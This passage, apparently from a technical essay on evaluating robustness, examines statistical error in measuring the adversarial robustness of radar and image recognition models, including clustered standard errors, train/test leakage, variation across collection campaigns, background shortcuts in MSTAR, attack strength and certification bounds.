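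The tester first calculates the overall accuracy $\hat R$ and subtracts it from every result. This gives a residual of $1-\hat R$ for each pass and $-\hat R$ for each failure. The next step is to add up the residuals within each cluster, square each cluster's total and sum the squares. The square root of that sum, divided by $n$, is the clustered standard error:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i \in c}(z_i-\hat R)\Big)^2}.$$

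If the results within a cluster are independent, positive and negative residuals mostly cancel and the formula gives roughly the ordinary standard error. If the results are identical, the residuals add up without cancelling and each cluster counts as a single observation.

Miller applied the method to results from Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, clustering raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. On MGSM, which poses each of 250 maths problems in ten languages, it raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62. On RACE-H, a reading test with about three questions per passage, the increase was only from 0.46 to 0.51.

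The design effect is the square of the ratio between the two errors. Solving for $\rho$, with clusters treated as equal in size, gives about 0.54 for DROP, 0.28 for MGSM and 0.09 for RACE-H. The 0.5 assumed above for radar sectors is therefore at the high end of this range, though correlations between language questions are only a loose guide to correlations between radar images of tanks.

The clusters also need to be independent of each other, and 10-degree sectors aren't quite independent, because chips at 9 and 11 degrees fall into different sectors but are nearly the same image. A tester can check for this by repeating the calculation with sectors of 20 and 30 degrees. If the standard error keeps growing, the narrower sectors were too small.

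The cluster bootstrap is an alternative based on resampling. The tester draws $G$ clusters at random with replacement, pools their images, calculates the accuracy, and repeats this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the resulting accuracies form the interval. Drawing whole clusters preserves the correlation between their images, whereas an ordinary bootstrap draws single images and treats them as independent. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a free Python library that includes this method.

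### Five passes and 300 frames

Both methods fail when there are only a few clusters, as is usual in physical trials. In an invented example, a drone makes five passes over a vehicle that carries an adversarial patch and records 60 frames on each. The model classifies 95%, 90%, 85%, 70% and 60% of the frames correctly on the five passes, or 80% overall. If the tester treats the 300 frames as independent, the normal interval is 80% ± 4.5 points.

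The residuals in the five passes sum to 9, 6, 3, −6 and −12. The squares of these sums total 306, and the square root, 17.5, divided by 300 gives a clustered standard error of 5.8 points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives ± 11.4 points. This interval is still too narrow because the residuals measure distance from the average of these same five passes, and five values always lie closer to their own average than to the true rate. A standard error estimated from five values is also very uncertain, and the multiplier 1.96 does not account for that.

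The usual correction for the first problem multiplies the variance by $G/(G-1)$, here 5/4, which raises the standard error to 6.5 points. For the second, the tester replaces 1.96 with the corresponding value of Student's t distribution with $G-1$ degrees of freedom, which is 2.78 for five passes. The interval becomes 80% ± 18 points, or 62% to 98%. The same calculation using only the accuracies of the five passes gives exactly this interval.

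| Method | 95% interval for the five passes |
|---|---|
| 300 independent frames | 75.5% to 84.5% |
| Cluster bootstrap | 68% to 91% |
| Clustered standard error, multiplier 1.96 | 68.6% to 91.4% |
| Clustered standard error, both corrections | 61.9% to 98.1% |

The design effect in this example is about 8, so the 300 frames are equivalent to about 38 independent ones. The intraclass correlation is only about 0.12, so the frames from one pass would include both successes and failures, and someone looking at them might well conclude that they were close to independent.

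The cluster bootstrap does no better than the uncorrected formula. Five passes allow only 3,125 possible draws, and the middle 95% of their averages run from 68% to 91%. A resample can't contain a pass worse than the worst one recorded, so the method can't account for worse passes that weren't flown.

MacKinnon and colleagues generally recommend a different bootstrap for regression, which includes a simple average as a special case. It keeps all the clusters and randomly flips the sign of each one's residuals. Five clusters have only 32 sign patterns, and each pattern has a mirror image that gives an equally extreme result. At least 2 of the 32 results, or 6%, are therefore as extreme as the real one, so the method cannot rule out any value at the 5% level.

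They also warn that the actual coverage of a clustered 95% confidence interval can be far from 95% when the sample is small. One of the methods they describe is the jackknife, which leaves out each cluster in turn and uses the spread of the resulting averages. For the five passes, the averages with one pass left out are 76.25%, 77.5%, 78.75%, 82.5% and 85%, which give a jackknife standard error of 6.5 points, with the correction already included.

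Passes of very different lengths are a further problem because the longest one dominates the average. *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (2023) reports simulations with 50 clusters, one far larger than the rest, in which some bootstrap tests rejected true hypotheses much too often but the jackknife methods performed well.

The clustered standard error formula fails when there is only one cluster. The residuals around an average always add up to zero, so a tester who treats each T62 as a cluster and has only one T62 gets a standard error of exactly zero, even though the data contain no information about how T62s differ. The same problem occurs when a tester clusters by collection campaign and has only one campaign.

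The multiplier falls from 2.78 with five clusters to 2.26 with ten and 2.09 with twenty. Having fewer than five is more dangerous, because the multiplier rises to 4.3 with three passes and 12.7 with two, which makes almost any interval too wide to be useful. This is a reason to fly more separate passes in a trial before recording more frames on each, though dividing a budget between vehicles and images needs its own calculation.

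### What recent patch trials recorded

Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, report a trial with three vehicles at two sites. A camera about 40 metres up recorded 5,225 frames of a side street, and a drone at about 60 metres recorded 2,126 frames of a car park, both at 25 frames a second. If the researchers kept every frame, that is less than five minutes of video in total. They divided the detector's average confidence that a vehicle was present when the patch was used by its average confidence without the patch, so a lower ratio means a more effective attack.

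Woo and Lee give one mean ratio for each combination of patch position, light and motion, without an interval, and count frames but not passes. The means point to strong clustering. Two results from the side street share a patch position, sunlight and a stationary vehicle, yet the ratio is 0.43 in one and 0.75 in the other, apparently because the vehicles differ. Hundreds of frames of each vehicle cannot show whether the ratio for a third vehicle would be nearer to 0.4 or to 0.8. They list the small number of vehicles and environments as a limitation. The caption of their results table also cites a 2022 study by Du and colleagues, so the recordings may not be new and the two papers may not be separate trials.

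*AdvDyn* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested infrared patches worn by people, so its results don't carry over to vehicles, but the design is typical. The researchers filmed 24 sequences of 100 frames at four distances and three angles. The patch defeated the detector in 94.5% of cases indoors, 82.4% in open country and 52.8% in urban surroundings. If the 2,400 frames were independent, the indoor figure would have a half-width of 0.9 points. With an assumed $\rho$ of 0.1 within a sequence, the design effect is 10.9 and the half-width is 3 points. Neither half-width includes the difference between settings, which is many times larger.

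Some of their later results seem to rest on far fewer images. In a final outdoor trial, two patch versions succeeded 82.35% and 68.63% of the time in open country, and 56.25% and 41.67% of the time in urban areas. The smallest counts that fit these percentages are 42 and 35 out of 51 images, and 27 and 20 out of 48. The 95% Wilson interval is 69.7% to 90.4% for 42 of 51, and 55.0% to 79.7% for 35 of 51. The two intervals overlap even before allowing for clustering.

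| Trial | Objects | Places or recordings | Images | Intervals with the physical results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Woo and Lee | 3 vehicles | 2 sites | 7,351 | none |
| Yuan and Zhang | 7 everyday objects | 7 scenes | about 2,135 | none |
| Chen and colleagues | people | 24 video sequences | 2,400 | none |

Yuan and Zhang's overall success rate in the physical images was 45.3%. If all of the images, about 2,135, are treated as independent, the 95% confidence interval has a half-width of 2.1 points. If images of the same scene had a correlation of only 0.1, the effective sample size would be 68 and the half-width 12 points. Readers would need the success rate for each scene to check which half-width is closer. Miller suggests reporting the number of clusters next to the number of questions, and physical trials could likewise report the number of passes, vehicles and sites.

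### Near-duplicates across a random split

Clusters cause a different error, called leakage, when some of their images are in the training set and others are in the test set. The model is then tested on images very similar to ones it was trained on, so its score overestimates its accuracy on new data. Widening the confidence interval doesn't correct this, because leakage shifts the estimate itself.

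*SRAW-Attack*, a January 2026 study of attacks on radar recognition, ran its attacks on the quarter of MSTAR that its random split had set aside for testing. If a test chip's two azimuth neighbours were assigned to training or testing independently, the probability that at least one is in the training set is $1 - (1/4)^2$, or 94%. For ATRNet-STAR's random 70/30 split, the probability is 91%, and it would be higher if the split also separated the four polarisations of a single view.

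The study's published rates also suggest that the attacked set was much smaller than a quarter of MSTAR. If the researchers calculated attack success rate as 1 minus the ratio of accuracy under attack to clean accuracy, all but one of the 99 success rates in their tables match a whole number of chips out of 195, to within 0.01 points. PGD's 48.33% success rate against the adversarially trained network then corresponds to 99 of 195 chips still correct, or 50.8%. In that case, the previous section's estimate of 51% holds regardless of how adversarial training affected the network's clean accuracy. The half-width of its confidence interval is 7 points if the chips are independent, before accounting for the leakage.

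*E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a set of photographs for sorting discarded computer hardware, offers a way to measure the problem. Its creators computed a 64-bit fingerprint of each image and grouped images whose fingerprints differ from the group's central image in at most 6 bits. The leakage rate is the share of test images with a member of their group in the training set:

$$L = \frac{\text{test images with a group member in training}}{\text{all test images}}.$$

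A random split of their images had a leakage rate of 75%. Assigning whole groups to either training or testing brought it to zero.

Similar problems occur in other military-relevant data. *Beyond the Performance Illusion* (2026) reports that random splits of VisDrone, a collection of drone video, put neighbouring frames of the same scene in both the training and test sets, which lets a model score well by memorising the background. *UniqueShip* (2026) examined two datasets of underwater recordings in which a random split can put the same ship on both sides. When the researchers used each vessel's identification number to keep all its recordings together, the models' scores fell.

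Those score drops concern unaltered recordings. Leakage probably inflates robust accuracy as well, since an adversarially trained network was trained on attacked versions of chips nearly identical to the test chips. The size of that effect on MSTAR is hard to guess, and the simplest way to measure it would be to run the same attack on a random split and on a grouped one.

MSTAR's records include each chip's azimuth and vehicle serial number, so a tester can group chips without fingerprints. The tester can hold out whole azimuth sectors, with a gap of several degrees on either side so that no test chip has a close neighbour in training. Holding out whole vehicles is stricter, but eight classes have only one vehicle, so the network would have no training images of them.

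## Why one collection campaign cannot show how results vary between campaigns

Grouping chips by azimuth corrects for the resemblance between neighbours, but it can't correct for something that every chip in the test shares. Most of the public MSTAR images come from one location, according to Liu and colleagues, although the full collection covers three grasslands. If the ground there makes vehicles unusually easy to recognise, it does so for every chip, and the spread of results within the test doesn't show the effect.

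### Variance between and within campaigns

Suppose that testers run one trained model, under one attack, on many collection campaigns. Campaign $j$ has its own true robust accuracy $R_j$. Over all campaigns, these values have an average $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\tau$. Within campaign $j$, the score on $n$ independent chips has the variance $R_j(1-R_j)/n$, and $R_j(1-R_j)$ averages $\mu(1-\mu)-\tau^2$ over the campaigns. The variance of one campaign's score is therefore

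$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat R_j) = \underbrace{\tau^2}_{\text{between campaigns}} + \underbrace{\frac{\mu(1-\mu)-\tau^2}{n}}_{\text{within a campaign}}.$$

Testing more chips shrinks only the within-campaign part. If the chips are correlated, the effective sample size takes the place of $n$.

If, for example, $\tau$ is 10 points and the average is 60%, the true robust accuracy lies between about 40% and 80% in 95% of campaigns. A tester with one campaign can estimate the average over campaigns only to within about ±20 points, however many chips the campaign has. A prediction of the next campaign's result is less certain, because that campaign also deviates from the average. The difference between two campaigns has a standard deviation of $10\sqrt{2}$, or about 14 points, so the prediction has a margin of about ±28 points.

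| Independent chips in the one campaign | Half-width from chips alone, points | Half-width for the average over campaigns | Half-width for the next campaign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 274 | 5.8 | 20.4 | 28.3 |
| 3,203 | 1.7 | 19.7 | 27.8 |
| 100,000 | 0.3 | 19.6 | 27.7 |

An estimate of $\tau$ has to come from the differences between campaign scores. With $J$ campaigns, the tester calculates the variance of the scores around their average $\bar R$ and subtracts $\bar v$, the average variance due to the chips:

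$$\hat\tau^2 = \frac{1}{J-1}\sum_{j=1}^{J}(\hat R_j-\bar R)^2 - \bar v.$$

With one campaign, the sum and the divisor are both zero, so the formula is undefined. A single score of 60% could come from campaigns that all give 60%, or from campaigns that average 80% with a standard deviation of 20 points, if the tester happened to pick a difficult one.

For the usual MSTAR test, even a range of ±20 points is too narrow. The calculation treats the tested campaign as a random one, but MSTAR researchers train and test on the same campaign. Any cue specific to that campaign raises the score, so the error is mostly upward.

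### Recognising vehicles by the ground around them

Such cues in MSTAR have been publicly known for two decades. Shaya reports that Schumacher and Rosenbach in 2004, and Schumacher and Schiller in 2005, found that several recognition methods scored highly by exploiting the clutter (radar echoes from the ground around the vehicle), which was the same in the training and test images. These researchers warned against extrapolating MSTAR results to real conditions. In 2018, Zhou and colleagues trained a network on clutter alone, and it classified over 40% of the chips correctly, four times the rate of guessing.

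In *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, Belloni, Aouf and colleagues trained an ordinary network on complete MSTAR chips, then blacked out the vehicle, its shadow or the clutter in the test chips to see which parts of the image the network uses. Accuracy fell from 98% to 33% without the clutter and to 27% without the vehicle. The results differed greatly between vehicle types.

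| Visible part of the test chip | All ten classes | T72 tank | BTR70 carrier | ZSU-23/4 gun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 98% | 97% | 100% | 99% |
| Vehicle and shadow | 33% | 17% | 5% | 99% |
| Shadow and clutter | 27% | 0% | 29% | 4% |
| Clutter only | 23% | 0% | 70% | 4% |

The network recognised the ZSU-23/4 from the vehicle itself. It recognised 70% of the BTR70 chips from the ground alone, but only 5% from the vehicle and its shadow without the ground. Any error calculated from the BTR70's 196 chips would describe how reliably the network recognises that patch of ground.

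Part of the fall from 98% to 33% may be an artefact, since the network had never seen blacked-out areas in training. Shaya avoided this by applying the same mask in training and testing. A network that saw only a square of 64 by 64 pixels around the vehicle reached 98.5%, against 99.1% on complete chips, so the vehicle alone carries almost enough information. The 73.3% that Shaya measured with the vehicle masked out shows how much the ground reveals about the class, but an ordinary network may use less of this information. The large pretrained network doesn't explain the result, because a small network trained from scratch reached 61.8% with the same mask.

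A more direct check is to replace the clutter in a trained network's test chips. Geng and colleagues did this, and Shaya reports that accuracy fell to between 50% and 60%.

### What happened on new ground

ATRNet-STAR covers varied terrain, so it allows the same check with real images. In its official scene-change test, the training images show sandstone and bare soil, and the test images show a factory site, a city and woodland. Shaya trained a network on the 19,584 chips from the simple scenes, tested it on the 77,791 from the cluttered ones, and repeated the training with three seeds. The study is a preprint and reports only clean accuracy.

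The experiment used four versions of the input to separate the sources of information: the complete chip, the chip with an 80 by 80 pixel square around the vehicle blacked out, that square alone, and a map of the square's location with no image. The map tested whether the vehicle's class could be inferred from its position in the chip.

| Input | Chips held out from the training scenes | Chips from new scenes |
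|---|---|---|
| Complete chip | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Background only | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Vehicle only | 94.7% | 30.8% |
| Position of the square only | 6.9% | 5.2% |

There are about 1,960 held-out chips from the training scenes, so a tester who treated them as independent would report 96.8% ± 0.8 points. On new scenes the score was 74 points lower. Guessing among the 40 types would give 2.5%. The problem was not apparent from the variation between the three seeds either, since their scores on new scenes had a standard deviation of only 0.8 points.

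The 74-point difference probably overstates the effect of the scene. Shaya used the held-out chips to decide when to stop training, and if those chips were a random tenth of the training set, many had near-duplicates among the chips the network learned from. Both would inflate the 96.8% measured on the held-out chips.

The background accounts for only part of the loss. Hiding it raised accuracy on new scenes by 8 points, but the vehicle-only network still lost 64 points. Some ground remains inside the square, because the typical vehicle fills only about 45 by 45 pixels. The vehicle's own image also changes with the scene. Liu and colleagues describe how neighbouring objects cast radar shadows over a vehicle or add their echoes to its own, and how trees weaken its reflections.

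The network scored 23.9% at the factory, 22.2% in the city and 20.0% in woodland, where the test includes only 11 of the 40 types. The standard deviation of these scores is about 2 points, so the new scenes were almost equally hard. The main error in the 96.8% is a bias that all three share. But one radar team recorded all three scenes with the same set of civilian vehicles, so results from a separate campaign with another radar and other vehicles could differ by more.

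Another campaign would probably also view the vehicles at a different depression angle. Shaya trained networks on one, two or three of ATRNet-STAR's four angles, always with 230 chips per class, and tested them at the remaining angles. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45. Networks trained on a single angle scored between 83% and 89% when tested at that same angle. In MSTAR's standard test, the training and test angles are only two degrees apart.

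Pretraining on radar images did not remove the dependence on the background. Shaya repeated the experiments with SARATR-X, a network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images. Its accuracy was 79.2% on MSTAR chips with the vehicle masked out, 6 points higher than the original network's. On ATRNet-STAR's new scenes, its accuracy was 16.8% with complete chips and 26.1% with only the vehicle visible.

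### A missile detector with a new sensor

The US Air Force had a similar experience when it changed sensors. In remarks reported by Defense One (*This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*), Major General Daniel Simpson, then assistant deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, described an experimental program. It first received data from a sensor looking for a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle, then from another sensor looking for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but was 90% confident, and he blamed the training data.

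Simpson described a test on data from a second sensor, though Military Times, which dates the case to 2021, later wrote that the program scored 25% "in real conditions". He did not give the number of images or missiles, or the accuracy on the first sensor's data. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so nobody can tell which change lowered the accuracy. An official's remark about one program can't support an estimate of $\tau$.

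It is still useful for understanding warning signs. A classifier calculates a confidence score for its own answer, and training adjusts that score to fit the training images. If Simpson's figures are right, an operator watching the confidence would have seen nothing wrong.

### Robust accuracy outside the training campaign

All these results are for unaltered images. No published study appears to have attacked a recognition model on images from a campaign excluded from its training data, so $\tau$ has not been measured for robust accuracy.

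The gap may come from how researchers divide the subject. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review, lists performance under unseen imaging conditions and stability under adversarial changes or jamming as separate requirements. Studies usually examine one or the other. For instance, the definition of robustness that Wickramasinghe and colleagues use fixes the attack and its budget but does not specify the campaign.

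Clean results do limit robust accuracy, which can't exceed clean accuracy on the same chips. An unaltered chip always lies within the attacker's budget, so a chip that the model gets wrong without an attack also counts as a failure under attack. Shaya's network therefore has a robust accuracy of at most 22.8% on the new scenes, whatever it would score on the old ones.

It is unknown whether adversarial training makes the loss in accuracy between campaigns larger or smaller. It could steer a network away from faint patterns in the ground, because an attacker can easily overwrite them. It could also teach the network to rely on coarse features of the site that a small pixel budget can't change, so the network would look robust until the site changed. ATRNet-STAR's scene split would allow a first test. Researchers could train a network adversarially on the simple scenes, run PGD on the cluttered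 ones, and compare the loss in accuracy with that of a network trained without attacks. The result would replace the assumed 10 points with a measurement, though only for civilian vehicles.

### Holding out campaigns, scenes and vehicles

The remedy is to test on whole campaigns that were kept out of training. With data from several campaigns, a tester can leave each one out in turn, train on the rest and report every score. The spread of those scores estimates $\tau$, although it also includes some variation from the separate training runs.

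A tester with only one campaign can hold out smaller units, such as scenes, recording periods or vehicles. Belloni and colleagues' group had recorded scale models of two tanks and an infantry fighting vehicle in a laboratory at three times, with a different background each time. They used each recording period for either training or testing, never both. Their network scored 92.5% on this laboratory set and 98.2% on MSTAR, but the laboratory test was also harder in other ways, since two of the three vehicles are very similar tanks and the turret positions differed between training and testing.

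MSTAR allows a limited version of this with vehicles. Kechagias-Stamatis and Aouf list one of its harder tests, in which the training set has one BMP2 and one T72 and the test set includes other vehicles of the same two types. A tester can learn something from this about differences between individual vehicles, but only for those two types.

A held-out unit often differs from the others in more than one respect. ATRNet-STAR's city scene has images in only one radar band, taken every 5 degrees around the vehicle, while the other scenes have two bands and images every 30 degrees. A loss of accuracy in the city would therefore mix the effects of the buildings and the radar settings. Testers can reduce the problem by comparing only images taken in the same band and at the same angles.

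The hold-out must also resemble the gap in training data that a user will face. An army may have images of its own vehicles from many campaigns but of a foreign tank from only one. Shaya simulated this by training on all 40 vehicle types at one depression angle but on only 30 of them at the angle used for testing. When the two angles were 45 degrees apart, accuracy on the ten missing types was 9.0%, compared with 22.4% when the network trained on no types at the test angle. The network assigned 89.5% of the missing types' chips to one of the 30 types it had trained on at that angle. Holding out the test angle for every type would therefore have overestimated accuracy on the missing ones.

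Shaya also recommends reporting background-only and vehicle-only accuracy next to every main score, which takes two extra training runs for each setting. The masked square should be the same size in every chip, or it would reveal the vehicle's size. If accuracy on the background alone is far above chance, the test can't distinguish a model that recognizes vehicles from one that recognizes the site. For robust accuracy, a tester could add an attack that changes only the ground pixels. A large drop under that attack would mean that the model relies on the ground.

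### Can a fixed benchmark still compare methods?

Many researchers accept these flaws and keep using MSTAR because it lets them compare methods on the same images. In *On the Utility and Limitations of the MSTAR Dataset*, Milligan (2026) similarly recommends it as a "controlled sandbox for algorithm development". He considers it excellent for learning to build radar classifiers but poor for validating operational robustness.

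There is a good statistical argument for this. If a campaign makes recognition 10 points easier for both models, the advantage cancels when the tester subtracts one score from the other. How well it cancels depends on the correlation $r$ between the two models' campaign effects. If both models vary between campaigns with the standard deviation $\tau$, then the difference between them varies with

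$$\tau\sqrt{2(1-r)}.$$

With $\tau$ at 10 points and $r$ at 0.9, this is 4.5 points, so a lead measured on one campaign is uncertain by about ±9 points when applied to other campaigns. With $r$ at 0.99, the uncertainty is still almost ±3 points. Leads of one or two points on MSTAR, common where clean accuracy is near 99%, are therefore poor evidence of a lead on other campaigns, even if the models respond to a new campaign in nearly the same way.

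The evidence on whether comparisons between methods hold across datasets is mixed. Belloni and colleagues trained networks with and without data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images. Augmentation raised accuracy from 95.5% to 98.2% on MSTAR and from 78.5% to 92.5% on their laboratory set. Testing only on MSTAR would have identified the better method but greatly underestimated its benefit on the laboratory set.

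ATRNet-STAR's standard random split gives a misleading result on masking the background. On that split, a network that saw complete chips beat one that saw only the vehicle, with 90.8% accuracy against 87.3%. On new scenes it lost, with 22.8% against 30.8%. Rankings of whole models can reverse in the same way. Results on MSTAR are inconsistent about masking. Dong, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer*, trained two older networks on chips cropped to different sizes and found that accuracy fell as more background became visible, whereas Shaya's newer network did slightly better with the background.

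The cancellation fails when one method depends more than the other on conditions specific to the campaign. This is a particular risk for defences that learn what normal images look like, such as the semantic smoothing of Brignac and colleagues, whose generative model learned from radar images. Testing on more MSTAR chips can't show whether that model could redraw a vehicle on unfamiliar ground.

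## Errors added by the attack and by the training run

Even on familiar terrain, measured robust accuracy depends on the tester's attack and the network's training run as well as on the chips. A weak attack makes the figure too high, and a different training run can move it in either direction.

### How a better attack lowers the figure

An attack can miss altered chips that would fool the model, so the measured figure is an upper bound on robust accuracy for the test chips under that threat model, as long as the attack stays within the budget.

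Suppose a model correctly classifies 200 of 500 independent chips under an attack. Its measured robust accuracy is 40%, with a 95% Wilson interval from 35.8% to 44.4%. A stronger attack with the same budget then makes the model misclassify 25 more of the same chips. Measured robust accuracy falls to 35%, which is outside the first interval, although neither the model nor the chips have changed. The interval describes how the score under the first attack would vary across other samples of chips, and all of those scores would be too high because the attack is weak.

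Only the upper end of such an interval applies to robust accuracy itself. The first test supports the claim that the model's robust accuracy is at most about 44%, but not that it is at least 36%.

The gap between attacks can be far larger than five points. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, compared three attacks on one published defence. Robust accuracy was 32.32% under the PGD attack from the original evaluation, 8.16% under an improved version of PGD, and 0.71% under a third attack.

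*Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2021) traces the overestimate of robustness to three compromises. One is the budget on pixel changes, which leaves out other changes that a person would hardly notice, such as a small rotation. This omission matters for claims about robustness against real opponents, but not for claims limited to a stated budget.

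The second compromise is the quantity that the attack tries to increase. Whether an answer is right or wrong gives no useful gradient, so most attacks raise the cross-entropy loss, which grows as the network's probability for the true class falls. But a higher loss doesn't always mean an error. If the true class has a probability of 20% and nine others share the rest equally, the loss is 1.61 and the answer is still right. If the true class has 45% and one rival has 50%, the loss is only 0.80 but the answer is wrong. An attack that maximizes the loss would choose the first case over the second. Xia and colleagues found such failed attacks on an adversarially trained network and called them gradient traps.

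The third compromise is the search, which can stop at a local peak. In extreme cases, known as gradient masking, the defence makes the gradient useless without removing the weakness. For example, a network that first rounds its input to a few brightness levels has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so PGD has no direction to follow. Xia and colleagues think a tester can completely eliminate only the second compromise, by choosing a better loss.

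### Fixed sets of attacks

RobustBench, the public ranking by Croce and colleagues, tests every model with the same set of four attacks, called AutoAttack. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss based on the gap between the true class's score and the other classes' scores. The third searches for the smallest change that causes an error. The fourth uses only the model's outputs, so it can work where gradients are useless. Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break, and an image counts toward robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it.

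AutoAttack lowered the published robust accuracy of almost every model that its developers tested. Talluri (2026), in *Auto-ART*, a preprint that summarises this literature, says the drop was often more than 10 points. For the three top-ranked models of 2021, a further attack that the developers had added to AutoAttack lowered the figures by only 0.01 to 0.06 points, or one to six of the 10,000 test images. For these models, the error left by the attack was probably small compared with the half-width of 0.9 points due to the draw of images.

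That reassurance covers only the kinds of model that RobustBench accepts. RobustBench excludes models with zero gradients, random elements, or an optimisation step inside the classifier, because standard attacks often fail on these even when the model isn't robust. Semantic smoothing, the radar defence by Brignac and colleagues, is random in this way because it redraws each vehicle from random viewing angles. According to Talluri, a 2025 study by Kassis and colleagues examined similar defences, which clean an image with a generative model before classifying it, and found that their robustness collapsed once the attack calculated the gradients correctly and sampled the randomness properly, even with a majority vote. The 94% that semantic smoothing scored under PGD needs the same kind of check.

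*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports that AutoAttack is still the standard tool, but the ranking is dated. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 186 adversarially trained models in the ranking's four tracks. The newest of the 98 in the main CIFAR-10 track dates from 2024, and the best has a robust accuracy of 75.28%, compared with 66.56% for the leader in 2021. These accuracies are upper bounds, and Talluri cites a later attack that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

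AutoAttack also takes a lot of compute, so researchers take shortcuts. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports tests on a fixed random quarter (2,500) of the CIFAR images, with 40 attack steps instead of 100 and one of the four attacks left out. Its scores were about 0.5 points higher than RobustBench's. The weaker attack can only raise a score, but the choice of images could shift it by about 1.6 points either way at a robust accuracy of 65%. These two effects can't be separated using only the total scores. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) reports AutoAttack results on 1,024 images, which gives a confidence interval with a half-width of 3 points at a robust accuracy of 50%.

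### Planting a weakness to test the attack

A fixed set of attacks may not suit a new kind of model, and a tester can't normally tell whether an attack failed because the model is robust or because the attack is weak. Zimmermann and colleagues addressed this by building a model with a known weakness and running the same attack on it.

For each test image, the tester generates random altered versions, some well inside the budget and some exactly at its limit. The tester keeps every layer of the network except the last and trains a new last layer to separate the two groups. If it separates them perfectly, the modified network puts the original image in the inner group, so every version at the limit is an adversarial example within the budget. The test score is the share of images for which the attack finds such an example, and the pass mark is 0.95. A random search with about the same number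 of tries shows whether these examples are too easy to find.

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defences, and eleven evaluations failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven defences with stronger attacks, and Zimmermann's team broke the other two. For one of these two, the original attack found the planted weakness in only 4% of images. The evaluation code did not freeze the network's batch normalisation, a step that rescales its internal signals, so the network changed during the attack. Correcting this and using 75 PGD steps instead of 20 raised the test score to 1.0 and cut the defence's robust accuracy from 60.15% to 1% or less. The other defence used a detector for altered images, which the original attack did not take into account. A better attack cut its robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

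The test missed two flawed evaluations. In one, the attack pushed images away from the model's predicted label instead of the true label, so it sometimes corrected the model's mistakes. The test can't detect this error because the modified network's initial prediction is always correct. In the other, a random search found the planted weakness more than 75% of the time, so even a weak attack could pass. Passing the test is therefore necessary but not sufficient for a reliable evaluation. Four of the improved attacks that broke defences also scored below 0.95, which suggests that better attacks exist.

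The method suits military data because it needs no new images. But its score is a proportion, so it is uncertain when measured on 50 chips. At that size the pass mark allows two misses, so an attack that finds only 90% of planted weaknesses would pass about 11% of the time.

### Two kinds of confidence in a certificate

A certificate is a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the model's answer for one image. Attacks give an upper bound on robust accuracy and certificates give a lower bound. Croce and colleagues say the lower bound is often far too low.

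Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, obtain certificates from random noise. They add noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to many copies of an image, classify them all and take the most common class as the answer. Let $p_1$ be the share of copies in that class and $p_2$ the share in the runner-up. The answer can't change for any alteration smaller than

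$$L = \sup_{\alpha>1}\sqrt{-\frac{2\sigma^2}{\alpha}\log\!\left(1-p_1-p_2+2\left(\frac{p_1^{1-\alpha}+p_2^{1-\alpha}}{2}\right)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}\right)},$$

where the size of an alteration is the square root of the summed squares of its pixel changes and $\alpha$ takes whichever value makes $L$ largest. The wider the gap between $p_1$ and $p_2$, the larger $L$ is.

The tester can only estimate $p_1$ and $p_2$ from a sample of noisy copies, so Li and colleagues replace $p_1$ with its lower Clopper-Pearson limit and $p_2$ with its upper one. If the network gives all 100 copies the same label, the limits are 96.4% and 3.6%, and the formula gives $L = 1.46\sigma$. If it gives 1,000 copies the same label, the formula gives $2.21\sigma$ for the same image and network. Each certificate still has up to a 5% chance of being wrong because of the random noise sampled, so Li and colleagues multiply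 the reported accuracy by 95%.

The choice of test images is a separate source of error. If 300 of 500 chips receive a certificate, the certified accuracy is 60%, or 57% after the correction. The interval due to the 500 chips is about 4 points either way. More noisy copies would let each certificate cover larger alterations, and a stricter confidence level would shrink the correction, but neither would narrow that interval. If a paper reports only "95% confidence", readers cannot tell whether it refers to the noise or to the chips.

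Combining a certificate and an attack gives a range for robust accuracy that accounts for a weak attack. Suppose that 150 of 500 chips have valid certificates and 225 survive an attack of the same size. The robust accuracy probably lies between 26.1%, the lower end of the interval for 150, and 49.4%, the upper end of the interval for 225. This range is wide, and it holds only for the certified size. Changing every pixel of a 128 by 128 chip by 8/255 amounts to 4.0 on the scale of $L$, but 1,000 unanimous copies with $\sigma = 0.25$ certify only 0.55.

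### One hundred slightly different test sets

Decision trees classify a case through a series of yes-or-no questions, and they are simple enough for software to check exactly whether any allowed change alters the answer. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2021) used this in *Beyond Robustness* to study the effect of the test set with no error from the attack. They trained groups of seven trees on three tables of medical and biological data. They made 100 new versions of each test set by moving every case a small random distance, and recorded the lowest and highest scores. These are the ranges at the largest distance, for ordinary training and for training designed to resist attacks.

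| Data and training | Accuracy over 100 test sets | Robust accuracy over 100 test sets |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, ordinary | 68.8% to 72.7% | 63.0% to 70.1% |
| Diabetes, robust | 70.8% to 74.7% | 67.5% to 73.4% |
| RNA, ordinary | 76.8% to 77.5% | 65.0% to 68.6% |
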